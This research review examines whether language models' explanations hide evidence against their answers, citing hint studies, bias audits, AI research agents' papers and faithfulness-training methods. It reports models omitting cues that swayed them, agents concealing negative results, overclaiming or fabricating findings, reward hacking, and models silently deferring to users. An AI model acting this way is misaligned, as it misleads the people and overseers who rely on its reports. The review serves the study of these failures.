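In one model, a pattern of activity predicted the expert's choice almost perfectly (R² = 0.95), and altering it had a bigger effect than altering a random pattern. But a control pattern fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the apparent evidence had nothing to do with which option the expert had chosen. One result in the fourth model passed its control, although the two changes compared differed in size.

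Under this standard, a failed test means only that a connection is "not established". Sceptics therefore can't conclude from an omission that the explanation was disconnected from the decision. Defenders of self-explanations are limited too, because finding a pattern inside the model doesn't show that the explanation used it.

### How far the replies answer the sceptics

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint studies confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A short text can't mention everything that influenced an answer, so a chain of thought may accurately describe part of the process and still leave out the hint. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought didn't mention a hint that had changed the answer. But when they replaced some of these chains with an ellipsis, the answer often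 changed again, so the reasoning had mattered.

They also generated many explanations for the same question and calculated the chance that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint. With 16 explanations, this chance reached nearly 90% for one model when the hint was a professor's opinion, but stayed below 50% for the other two. Generating more explanations made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks.

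The 90% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a researcher can read all 16 explanations but a doctor normally sees one. If each explanation independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of the 16 did would be about 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶). For counterevidence, calling an explanation incomplete doesn't answer the complaint, because supporters of two-sided reports object to the incompleteness itself.

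Another reply is that some problems are too hard for a model to solve without writing out intermediate steps. The chain of thought is then part of the computation, as Barez and colleagues accept, so it is likely to contain at least some of what determined the answer. This reply doesn't cover post-hoc explanations, and it may apply to fewer chains of thought over time. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026).

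Barez and colleagues defend holding models to a standard of faithfulness, even though people also give inaccurate accounts of their own reasons. They argue that investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas many users don't check a model's chain of thought. They add that researchers may inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts.

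The most direct reply is that a model's explanation contains information that outsiders lack. In support of this, Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage when predictors read a model's own explanation instead of another model's. This counts against the strongest form of scepticism, which holds that self-explanations are no better than a well-informed guess. But a doctor can't tell from an average advantage whether the explanation in front of her is accurate. Sceptics also propose replacing the model's explanation with a measurement of what changed its answer, and beating another model's explanation doesn't show that a self-explanation is as reliable as that measurement.

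A model's own account could still reduce the number of measurements needed by suggesting which facts to test. The two-sided report on the heart patient names three facts, so checking it would take only three extra runs. Those runs would expose a false claim about the ECG, but finding a fourth fact that the report left out would require testing facts the model didn't mention.

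## Do models leave out the evidence against their answers?

To measure how often models omit counterevidence, researchers need to identify the evidence against each answer without relying on the model's explanation. They have done this by using separate classifiers, editing the input, and examining the files that AI research agents leave behind.

### Words for and against a label

Patil sorted words into supporting and contradicting evidence using classifiers, which score each word by multiplying its prominence in the text by a learned weight. A positive score supports the label the classifier chose, and a negative score counts against it. Patil then checked whether DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned the strongest words on each side, up to five per side. The figures below use one of the two types of classifier, and the other gave a similar pattern.

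| Texts | DeepSeek-R1's answer | Supporting words mentioned | Contradicting words mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| News items | Correct | 53% | 15% |
| News items | Wrong | 47% | 25% |
| Encyclopedia-style descriptions | Correct | 52% | 12% |
| Encyclopedia-style descriptions | Wrong | 30% | 21% |
| Film reviews | Correct | 28% | 13% |
| Film reviews | Wrong | 21% | 20% |

The explanations of correct answers mention more supporting evidence than opposing evidence, but much of this gap could arise because the supporting words are stronger. A news item that is plainly about sport has strong sports words and only weak words for any other topic. A model that listed the strongest words, whether they supported or opposed its answer, would also list more supporting words than opposing ones.

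A word that contradicts the classifier's answer may support DeepSeek-R1's, so the higher figures for contradicting words on wrong answers may not mean that DeepSeek-R1 reports more counterevidence when it is mistaken. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a news item about a football club selling shares "sports", and DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels it "business". The words "shares" and "profit" count against "sports", so an explanation that cites them appears to mention contradicting evidence, even though they were DeepSeek-R1's reasons for answering "business".

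Patil's word-removal check supports this reading. Compared with deleting random words from the 7,458 news items, deleting the strongest contradicting words corrected 270 wrong answers and made 98 right ones wrong. In the 270 corrected cases, the deleted words had probably supported DeepSeek-R1's wrong answer rather than contradicted it. Deleting the strongest supporting words had a smaller net effect, making 276 right answers wrong and correcting 230 wrong ones.

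Mixed texts, which contain stronger evidence on both sides, could produce the same pattern. A model is more likely to get them wrong, and its explanation has more contrary evidence to mention. To rule this out, a study would have to compare right and wrong answers on equally mixed texts and label each word by its effect on DeepSeek-R1.

### The effects of whole concepts

*Walk the Talk?* measures how concepts in a question, such as a patient's vital signs, affect the model's own answers. A second model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts and rewrites the question with one of them removed or changed. The researchers collected 50 responses to each version. Because 50 responses give a noisy estimate, they fitted one statistical model to all the questions, assuming that concepts of the same kind, such as clinical tests, have effects of similar size.

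If P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and P′(y) is its probability after the edit, the effect of the edit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ P′(y) log[P′(y) / P(y)],

which the researchers average over all the edits to a concept. The faithfulness score is the correlation between this effect and how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered, so a score of 1 means that explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

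| Model | Medical questions | Social bias questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.62 |

Each score comes from only 30 questions and is very uncertain. For Claude's medical explanations, the 90% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.59. All three models are old. The results are still evidence that the explanations only loosely matched what actually influenced the medical answers. Clinical tests tended to have large effects, but the models mentioned some of them often and others rarely.

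These effects have a size but no direction, because the divergence can't be negative. For the heart patient, removing the normal ECG gives an effect of 0.063, and removing age gives 0.027. The method would therefore detect the ECG's effect, which tests based on flips miss, and would penalise a model that kept leaving the ECG out. But, like the CCT, it would accept "because of the normal ECG" as a correct mention.

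Two of the published examples show in which direction the omitted concept shifted the answers. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that they couldn't tell. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help with measurements. Mentioning wealth had therefore made both models more likely to say they couldn't tell, yet GPT-4o's explanations never cited it. In the other example, GPT-3.5 preferred a woman to a man for a nursing job in 74% of responses, and still preferred the woman in 70% after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, but its explanations never cited gender.

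Both omitted factors favoured the answer. In the medical case where Claude never mentioned the patient's mental status, the published effect has a size but no direction, so it doesn't show whether Claude left out evidence for or against its answer.

Some of the same researchers have since proposed a remedy. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Nahian, Guttag and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit real influences, from unsound ones, which cite factors that had no influence. To fix incomplete explanations, the researchers delete from the input every concept the explanation didn't credit and run the model again. This made explanations more faithful on two datasets.

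The remedy could make an explanation complete only by removing the evidence against the model's answer. If the model explains its diagnosis by the chest pain and the patient's age, the procedure deletes the normal ECG, and the probability of heart disease rises from 79% to 92%.

Researchers can also look for omissions without listing concepts. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, asked whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the model's output. They had the model write new inputs that fitted its explanation and answer them, then compared those answers with the original one. For example, "Yes, because of the chest pain" fits patients with normal, abnormal or missing ECGs. The model's estimates would differ between these patients, so this explanation would score worse than one that also gave the ECG result.

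Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient, and that those from larger or more accurate models were not much better. An insufficient explanation may have left out a supporting fact, such as the patient's age, rather than evidence against the answer. The paper also proves that the same explanation can be sufficient for one range of alternative inputs and insufficient for another, so the score depends on which inputs the test uses.

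### Unmentioned biases in decisions about people

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) measured effects that push a decision toward acceptance or rejection. They tested seven models on job, loan and university applications. A language model suggested features that might affect the decisions, and the researchers created two versions of each application that differed in one feature. They counted a feature as an unmentioned bias if it changed the acceptance rate by a statistically significant amount and the models cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

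Most of the biases the search found were between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. Five of the seven models favoured female job candidates without citing gender, and three favoured loan applicants described as proficient in English. The search can miss biases because it tests only features that the first model suggests.

These are again omitted reasons for the answer, because removing counterevidence can't flip a yes-or-no decision. Any omitted counterevidence would be in the applications where the decision stayed the same. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to approve loan applicants from minority religions. When it rejected one of them, the applicant's religion had probably counted towards approval but been outweighed. The researchers didn't check whether the explanations for those rejections mentioned religion.

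One published pair of responses does involve counterevidence. Claude Sonnet 4 read two versions of a loan application with the same finances but different statements about religion. It rejected one, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

The explanation for the approval looks like a two-sided report, but it doesn't mention religion. Across 2,500 applications, religion shifted approvals by 3.7 percentage points, and Claude cited it in only 12.4% of flips. The researchers collected one response to each version, so this particular flip could be due to chance. If religion did cause it, Claude reported the evidence against approval but gave a false account of why it approved the application anyway.

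Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic features far more often than the other models. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes dismissed such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues counted dismissals as mentions, so a high rate of mentions doesn't show that a model describes a feature's role accurately.

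### False complaints about the rejected option

When a model chooses between several candidates, evidence for a rival is evidence against its choice. The model's explanation can omit that evidence or deny that it exists. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this with small open models. Each model read short profiles of people or films, picked the one that answered a question, and said what was missing from a profile it had ruled out.

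In a pilot with three models and 40 questions, the models gave such a reason in 21% of cases without being asked and 73% when asked. About 32% of the specific reasons were false, because the profile contained the fact the model called missing. A false complaint can mislead a reader more than silence would. But the overlooked fact may not have favoured the rival, since a candidate can have a date of birth in its profile and still be the wrong answer. The 32% therefore measures false statements about the text, and the rate of concealed counterevidence could be much lower.

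Rastogi then took true complaints about missing facts and supplied the facts. For one question, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose which of two films had the director who died later. It ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a date of death, Llama switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place had no effect.

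The results across all the questions were mixed. The table shows how many times only one of the two sentences made the model switch to the rival answer it had rejected.

| Models and design | Only the missing fact | Only the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | 25 | 7 |
| Three other models, four options | 10 | 6 |
| First three models, six options | 32 | 15 |

Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it came from about 380 questions, so supplying the fact rarely changed the choice. The two kinds of sentence also differed in fluency, and the effect weakened when Rastogi compared the pairs closest in fluency. In the six-option design, even the irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when it was in the rejected rival's profile than when it was in the profile of an option the model hadn't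 mentioned. Some switches may therefore happen because any change to a close rival's profile can change the decision.

A model's objection to a rival can be honest even if correcting it doesn't change the model's choice, because the model may have had other reasons to reject that rival. The experiment suggests that stated objections sometimes affect the choice, but it doesn't show how often models conceal a rival's strengths.

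### Noticing counterevidence and ruling against it

A model may notice the normal ECG and still leave it out of its explanation. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) had models judge claims against a set of evidence, with the option to answer that the evidence conflicted. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models judged the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 96%.

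Four recent models gave a one-sided verdict on 21% to 48% of the 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, although they were instructed not to. In another condition, Xu had the models list the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra then gave 27 one-sided verdicts, and in 18 of those its own list included evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 gave 33 one-sided verdicts, and its list included such evidence in 23.

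These models could therefore often report opposing evidence when prompted. It is less certain whether they were wrong to give a verdict, because Xu didn't complete a planned human check of the dataset's labels. The lists also don't show that the opposing evidence lowered the probability the model assigned to its verdict, since a model can list an objection because the prompt requires one and still give it no weight.

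Something similar can happen when no one asks the model for both sides. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), researchers read 48 chains of thought in which a model used an earlier passage in its input to support a recommendation. In 25, the model first stated a limitation of that evidence. In one, it noted that the passage suggested only a correlation, then used it to justify publishing a text after a single proofread. The researchers didn't choose the 48 at random, so the proportion can't be generalised.

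A model might also settle on an answer early and then reason towards it. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) distinguishes this motivated reasoning from unfaithfulness. Motivated reasoning is biased from the start, but the chain of thought may represent it accurately. Suppose a model ignored the ECG because it had already settled on heart disease. An explanation that left out the ECG would be faithful, since the ECG never affected the answer, but the diagnosis would be poorly reasoned.

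Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, found signs of motivated reasoning inside three small open models. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions and studied the chains of thought that didn't mention the hints. The model's internal activity before it wrote anything predicted whether the hint would change its answer about as accurately as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole chain of thought. Internal activity at the end of the chain was a more accurate predictor than GPT-5 nano.

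This suggests that the hint had partly settled the answer before the visible reasoning began. As in other hint studies, the researchers didn't check what happened to the evidence for the model's original answer. Motivated reasoning is therefore a plausible reason that models omit counterevidence, but these results don't show how much they omit.

### What research agents leave out of their papers

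The strongest evidence of one-sided reporting comes from AI agents that run studies and write them up. These agents leave behind code, logs and data, so researchers can compare each paper with what the agent found. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 tasks based on published science to eight systems, including ones built on Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An AI judge examined the files from all 800 runs.

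| Failure found at least once | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Identified a critical flaw but kept the conclusion | 82.5% |
| Overclaimed and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| Described methods that didn't match the code | 72.1% |
| Omitted critical limitations | 62.2% |
| Left contradictory evidence unaddressed | 60.8% |

The judge agreed with human experts about 92% of the time on whether a particular failure was present, based on 50 runs that both had labelled. Fei and colleagues are less certain of the labels for some failures, including the one at the top of the table, because those labels require a judgment about the agent's thinking. Still, concealed negative results would be rare only if the reported rates were large overestimates.

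The second row combines omission (leaving out a relevant result) with overstatement (claiming more than the results support), but either can occur alone. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an omission in a paper whose numbers were all reproducible. That paper's abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned comparisons that had given different results. The agent added the missing comparisons after a reviewer objected.

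The abstract of another paper in the same study reported a gain from embeddings, which represent data as lists of numbers, although shuffled embeddings had produced changes just as large. After the review, the agent wrote that it had not established this gain. Adding the missing evidence to a paper doesn't necessarily correct an overstated claim. In one of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent had identified a broken baseline in its own work and still opened the abstract with a claim that relied on that baseline.

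Fabrication is a different fault from omitting counterevidence, because disclosing counterevidence would not repair a paper whose supporting evidence doesn't exist. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced made-up or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

Agents don't always favour the more impressive result. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents started with more marketable claims and replaced them with negative results. Seven of 11 people had expected them to cherry-pick or otherwise massage the results. Two papers are weaker evidence than 800 runs, but they show that one-sided reporting isn't inevitable.

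Writing a research paper is also a different task from explaining a diagnosis. Published papers tend to favour positive findings, and an agent may copy that habit. A negative result in the agent's files counts against the paper's claim by scientific standards, whether or not it made the agent less confident. Cases where an agent wrote down a flaw but kept its conclusion are closer to omitted counterevidence, because the agent had at least recognised the problem.

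### The measurement that is missing

It is well established that models leave out factors that favoured their answers, and that research agents leave unfavourable results out of their papers. It is plausible that models routinely omit evidence that lowered their confidence, but none of these studies measures how often they do.

*SAE-Audit* (2026) comes close to testing whether models leave out opposing evidence, because it checks the direction of effects. Language models made predictions about clinical trials, such as whether a trial would be completed, and quoted up to five passages as evidence. Deleting those passages moved the predictions in the expected direction for 68% to 74% of trials. But this tests only the evidence a model cites. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) has the same limit, since its main test of eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models covers only the three factors each model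 ranked highest.

A direct study could use the signed test described earlier, applied to facts that the explanation doesn't mention as well as those it does. It would also have to compare facts of equal weight. The evidence for an answer is usually stronger than the evidence against it, so a model that simply names the strongest facts will mention more support. If s is again a fact's effect on the log-odds of the answer, the bias at a given weight w is

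P(mentioned | s = +w) − P(mentioned | s = −w).

A value of zero means that the model is equally likely to mention supporting and opposing facts of equal weight. If explanations mentioned 70% of supporting facts and 30% of opposing facts, all with a weight of 1.2, the bias would be 40 percentage points. A single explanation can also suggest this bias. For example, "Yes, because of the chest pain and the patient's age" mentions age, which has a weight of only 0.5 in favour of the answer, but omits the ECG, which has a weight of 1.2 against it.

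Measuring s takes a lot of computation. Xu tried to read the strength of competing verdicts from the probabilities that models assigned as they wrote their answers, but the chosen verdict had a probability of at least 99.998% in all 279 usable responses. Researchers would instead have to estimate s from repeated runs. They would also have to delete some facts together, because when two reasons are each enough to support a verdict, deleting only one may not change the verdict.

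Existing data might be enough for a first estimate. The 50 responses to each version of a question in *Walk the Talk?* could show which way each concept pushed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues have released their raw results, so someone could check how often the models mentioned a favoured feature when they rejected an applicant who had it.

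## Can training reward honest reporting of counterevidence?

Several groups have trained models to explain themselves more faithfully. Most of their methods change something in the input, check whether the answer changes, and reward explanations that fit the result. This works well for facts that flip the answer. The normal ECG lowers the heart patient's estimate only from 92% to 79%, which doesn't flip the answer, so what a model learns to say about the ECG depends on the details of each reward.

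### Rewarding a match between mentions and flips

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) turned phi-CCT into a training signal for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Phi-CCT is the correlation between whether a model mentions an insertion and whether that insertion flips its answer.

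The researchers first insert something into a question, either a random word such as "smilingly" or an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They run the model with and without the insertion and record whether the answer changed. Then they show the model the altered question together with its answer, and it writes 16 explanations. A program searches each explanation for the insertion. With M for a mention and F for a flip, as in phi-CCT, the reward is

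r = 1 if M = F, and r = 0 otherwise.

Most insertions don't change the model's answer, so a model could get a high reward by never mentioning them. If only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer, as in one dataset described earlier, that model would get an average reward of 0.986. Cheah and colleagues therefore kept generating insertions until half of their examples had one that changed the answer. With that balance, a model that always mentions the insertion or never does gets an average reward of 0.5.

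The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, on sentence pairs and questions about social situations. The table gives the models' phi-CCT scores on questions from the same two datasets that were left out of training, and on two new datasets.

| Model and type of insertion | Before training | After training | After training, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
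| Qwen, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

The gains are large on familiar datasets. On new ones, they persisted in full only for Qwen with opinions, and the scores for random words stayed close to zero. Cheah and colleagues nonetheless describe generalisation across datasets as consistent.

Cheah and colleagues also tried supervised training, in which a model imitates correct examples. The examples answered only "yes" or "no" to whether an insertion had changed the model's decision. The models got better at detecting influence, but when asked to explain a decision, they often wrote that the inserted word had not affected it. The researchers conclude that supervised training teaches models to detect an influence but not to disclose it.

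The paper's detection scores are inconsistent. The text gives the supervised scores for opinions as 0.664 and 0.607, which are identical to the reinforcement learning scores and were probably copied from them by mistake. The table of supervised results gives 0.271 for Llama and 0.592 for Qwen. It also shows Llama scoring 0.623 on opinions after training on random words, more than twice its score after training on opinions, so two rows may have been swapped. The conclusion about disclosure is also limited, because these models were trained only to give one-word answers, not to write explanations that named an influence.

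The reinforcement learning made explanations shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, since a shorter explanation is less likely to mention something by mistake. Cheah and colleagues warn that this could remove context a human overseer needs. They found no increase in copying from the question.

The other side effect is that the labels can become outdated. The researchers labelled the insertions only once, before training, according to whether each one flipped the model's answer. As training changes the model, an insertion that used to flip its answer may stop doing so. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels rather than from better disclosure. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure the drift, and they give conflicting accounts of whether their final scores use the trained model's decisions or the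 original ones.

The reward also has phi-CCT's problem with outweighed evidence. "Yes, because of the chest pain" scores 1, and adding "despite the normal ECG" lowers the score to 0. Balancing the data doesn't help, because it changes how many examples are flips but not the score for an honest mention in the other examples.

One of the published examples comes close to this case. The prompt asks what Sasha needed to do before performing well in a dance show, and adds that a colleague chose "impress her teacher". Qwen answered "attend dance class" with and without the colleague's opinion. Its explanation didn't mention the colleague and earned full reward. Nobody measured whether the opinion made Qwen less confident, but if it did, the reward encouraged Qwen to hide evidence that counted against its answer but didn't change it.

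### Rewarding reasoning that predicts another answer

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead reward a chain of thought for simulatability. They add a cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, to a two-option question and run the model with and without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question, the chain of thought and the answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the cue.

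If the simulator's prediction is right, the chain of thought counts as faithful. If it is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the chain of thought up to ten times, stopping when the simulator predicts correctly. Training makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. The process repeats with new outputs for up to six rounds.

When a cue has changed the model's answer, the rewriter always writes an argument for the answer the model gave without the cue, then a statement that it is changing its answer because of the cue.

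In one example of the effect, a woman ate the last donut although her husband had said he was saving it for the morning. The user asks whether this was morally unacceptable and adds, "I think the answer is no, but what do you think?" Without that remark, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answers yes. With it, the model answered no before training, reasoning that the act was minor and perhaps rude, and didn't mention the user's opinion. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was "clearly inconsiderate" and that it would answer yes, but then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and answered no.

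The trained model's reasoning is close to a two-sided report. It gives the evidence against the final answer and the real reason the model decided against it. But the rewriting instructions call for strong support for the other answer, however close the decision was. A reader learns that the model would otherwise have said yes, but can't tell whether it was 51% or 99% sure.

On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, training raised recall (the share of flips that the simulator could identify from the chain of thought) from 12% to 87%. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the model was not just making the same admission every time. Prompting for faithful reasoning helped much less. In a test with a Qwen model, the best prompt, which described the simulation test in detail, improved the overall score by 11 points, compared with 36 for training.

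Rewriting also worked better than reinforcement learning with the same reward. It reached a score of 78% in two hours, whereas reinforcement learning took more than ten hours and lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187. Rewriting left the length almost unchanged, which suggests that faithful reasoning does not have to be long.

Gains were much smaller when the second question differed in some ordinary way, such as asking about a different substance or adding a fact. Simulators improved by about two percentage points across four datasets. The chains of thought had become more informative on two of these datasets, while on the other two the model's answers had only become easier to predict.

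For the heart patient, this reward neither encourages nor discourages mentioning the ECG, because a simulator will correctly predict "yes" without the ECG whether or not the model mentions it.

The rewriting step can do more harm than Cheah and colleagues' reward. Their reward teaches a model to keep quiet about outweighed evidence, but rewriting could teach it to deny that the evidence mattered. When the answer is the same with and without the cue, the rewriter must state explicitly that the cue had no influence. This rule depends only on the answer, so it applies even if the cue lowered an estimate from 92% to 79%. The statement would then be false, but the simulator would still accept it.

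Different test questions could correct this. If the second patient differed in two ways, as in the earlier example, a simulator would need information about the counterevidence to predict the model's answer. The simulator could also predict the model's probability instead of its answer. Information about the ECG would then help even with a single deletion.

### Cues that argue against an option

All these cues spoke in favour of an option. Hase and Potts also trained Qwen3-235B on four dissuading cues, including a comment that marked an option "INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM" and a professor's statement that an option was wrong. They scored the simulator with

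G = √[recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)],

which is zero for a simulator that always predicts a flip and for one that never does.

| Type of cue | Answers changed by the cue | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading | 22% | 34% | 72% |
| Dissuading | 18% | 53% | 57% |

The experiment measured whether models report cues that helped decide their answers, so it doesn't show that models can't learn to report counterevidence. Suppose a model would choose A, and a comment marks A as incorrect. If the model switches to B, this dissuading cue helped decide its final answer. With two options, evidence against A is evidence for B, so the cue isn't counterevidence to that answer. If the model stays with A but becomes less confident, the comment is counterevidence that other evidence outweighed.

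The score credits disclosure only when the model switches its answer. When the model keeps its answer, the simulator can correctly predict no change whether or not the chain of thought mentions the comment. The same is true when a persuading cue fails. If a professor recommends B and the model still chooses A, the professor's opinion may also be evidence that was outweighed. So the study contains many cases of probable counterevidence with both types of cue, but its score doesn't show how the model reported them.

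It is unclear why disclosure of dissuading cues improved so little. Hase and Potts point out that these cues rely on words such as "not" and "incorrect", and that research from 2019 found language models poor at handling negation. The design of the questions gives this suggestion some support. When there are only two options, "A is incorrect" and "B is correct" mean the same thing in practice, so the wording is a plausible cause.

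However, the negated cues changed the model's answer almost as often as the persuading ones did, so the model could process the negation well enough to act on it. It also reached perfect performance on the training questions, so it could write suitable admissions and the simulator could interpret them. But it failed to generalize to new questions containing the same cues. Negation might still make generalizing harder, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Hase and Potts tried cues without negation, such as a bully recommending an option, but these didn't strongly dissuade the models. A cue such as "students who chose A lost marks" might separate the two explanations.

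### Admitting to a cue before learning to exploit it

A model is reward hacking when it exploits a flaw in its scoring to earn high marks without doing the task as intended. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) taught a model to admit reward hacking instead of trying to prevent it, using a method they call verbalization fine-tuning.

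They began with questions on which a cue had changed the answer of Llama 3.1 8B without the chain of thought acknowledging it. For each one they took the reasoning that Llama had written without the cue, and had Claude 4 Sonnet edit it as little as possible so that it credited the cue for the new answer. Llama then trained on the edited versions. Next came reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward, which paid for the wrong answers that cues suggested. The measure of success was the share of all responses that followed a cue without admitting it:

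undetected share = cue influence × (1 − disclosure rate).

The results below are for cues that did not appear in the first stage of training.

| First stage of training | Disclosure rate at the end | Undetected share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 88% |
| Ignoring cues | 1% | 99% |
| Disclosing cues | 94% | 6% |

All three versions learned to follow the cues more than 99% of the time. Verbalization fine-tuning alone had raised disclosure from 8% to 43%. Training with the flawed reward then raised it to 94%, presumably because reasoning openly about the cue was by then an easy way to get the reward. Training the model to ignore cues backfired, because once it was rewarded for following them, it did so and almost never mentioned them.

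Verbalization fine-tuning is supervised, so it also qualifies Cheah and colleagues' conclusion. Supervised training can teach disclosure if the examples contain disclosures.

The paper's treatment of cues that didn't change the model's answer is less encouraging. In those cases, Turpin and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with what it had written without the cue, to reinforce its resistance. If a professor's recommendation made Llama less confident but didn't change its answer, the reasoning in the training example would not mention the professor. That is reasonable if the aim is to catch reward hacking, but it teaches the model to omit counterevidence that wasn't strong enough to change its answer.

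### Confessions

OpenAI has tried separating the report from the answer. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, GPT-5 Thinking answered a prompt and was then asked for a confession. The confession had to list the explicit and implicit instructions that applied, assess how well the answer had followed them, and describe any ambiguities or uncertainties in them. A separate model scored the confession. The ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that 25% of training included confessions.

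The score for the confession depended only on its honesty. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards a model for turning itself in while letting it keep the reward for its original misbehaviour. The model then has no reason to hide a fault to protect that original reward. The researchers hypothesise that such training produces "maximally honest confessions".

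A separate report could help in the heart patient's case. If the people or models grading answers prefer a confident diagnosis, mentioning the ECG in the main answer may lower the model's score, but mentioning it in a later report would not. However, a confession is designed mainly to report broken rules, so it would cover the omitted ECG only if the instructions had required the model to disclose such evidence. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* describes a report that also covers the model's uncertainty, where the ECG could fit more naturally.

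Grading is the harder problem. A grader can often check an admission such as "I ignored the word limit" by reading the answer, but the answer doesn't show that the ECG lowered the model's estimate by 13 points. A grader who sees only the patient's notes, the diagnosis and the confession can reward a confession for sounding medically sensible, which would train the model to write plausible confessions whether or not they are true. To reward confessions that report the ECG's actual effect, someone has to run the model without the ECG and give the grader the result.

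### Whether the gains carry over

Developers can't measure the effect of every fact in every conversation, so training on a limited set of cases is useful only if it changes how models explain other decisions.

The results for planted cues are good. After training on general-knowledge questions, the smaller gpt-oss-20b's score rose on three datasets it had not trained on: from 25% to 72% on medical examination questions, from 55% to 90% on science questions, and from 36% to 64% on everyday moral questions. However, Hase and Potts found no transfer between training on cues and training on ordinary changes to a question, so a model that has learned to admit deferring to a professor may still have learned very little about describing how it weighed an ECG.

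They offer a possible reason for the weaker results on ordinary changes. In one experiment, they put the cue in the other question instead of the one the model had to explain. The model would then have needed to describe how a cue would affect it without knowing which cue to expect, and in practice it guessed. Outweighed evidence is easier in this respect, because the ECG is already in the patient's notes.

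Cheah and colleagues tested whether training on one type of insertion transferred to another. They report that Llama scored 0.178 on opinions after training only on random words, and they suggest that it had partly learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure. But in their table, 0.178 is the score for training on opinions and testing on random words. The score for training on random words and testing on opinions is 0.057, up from 0.038 before training. This is very weak evidence that training on random words taught Llama a general rule.

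Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, found broader transfer with simpler explanations. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and calculated its influence on the model's answer:

I(w) = P(answer, full text) − P(answer, text without w).

The model then trained on 50,000 examples that named the most influential word. An explanation counted as faithful if blanking out the named word flipped the answer. For the larger of the two models, with 13 billion parameters, this happened for 25.5% of short social media posts after training, up from 14.0%. Training on the posts also raised the rate by 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on news topics. Learning to name influential words also made the models better at editing a text to reverse their own answer, although they had not practised that.

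These rates are low partly because a single word rarely decides the answer. Even the training examples flipped the answer only about 30% of the time. But the improvement across different tasks suggests that the model had learned more than a list of suitable words. It tended to pick words such as "hate" and "not" for posts, and names such as "Iraq" and "Google" for news items.

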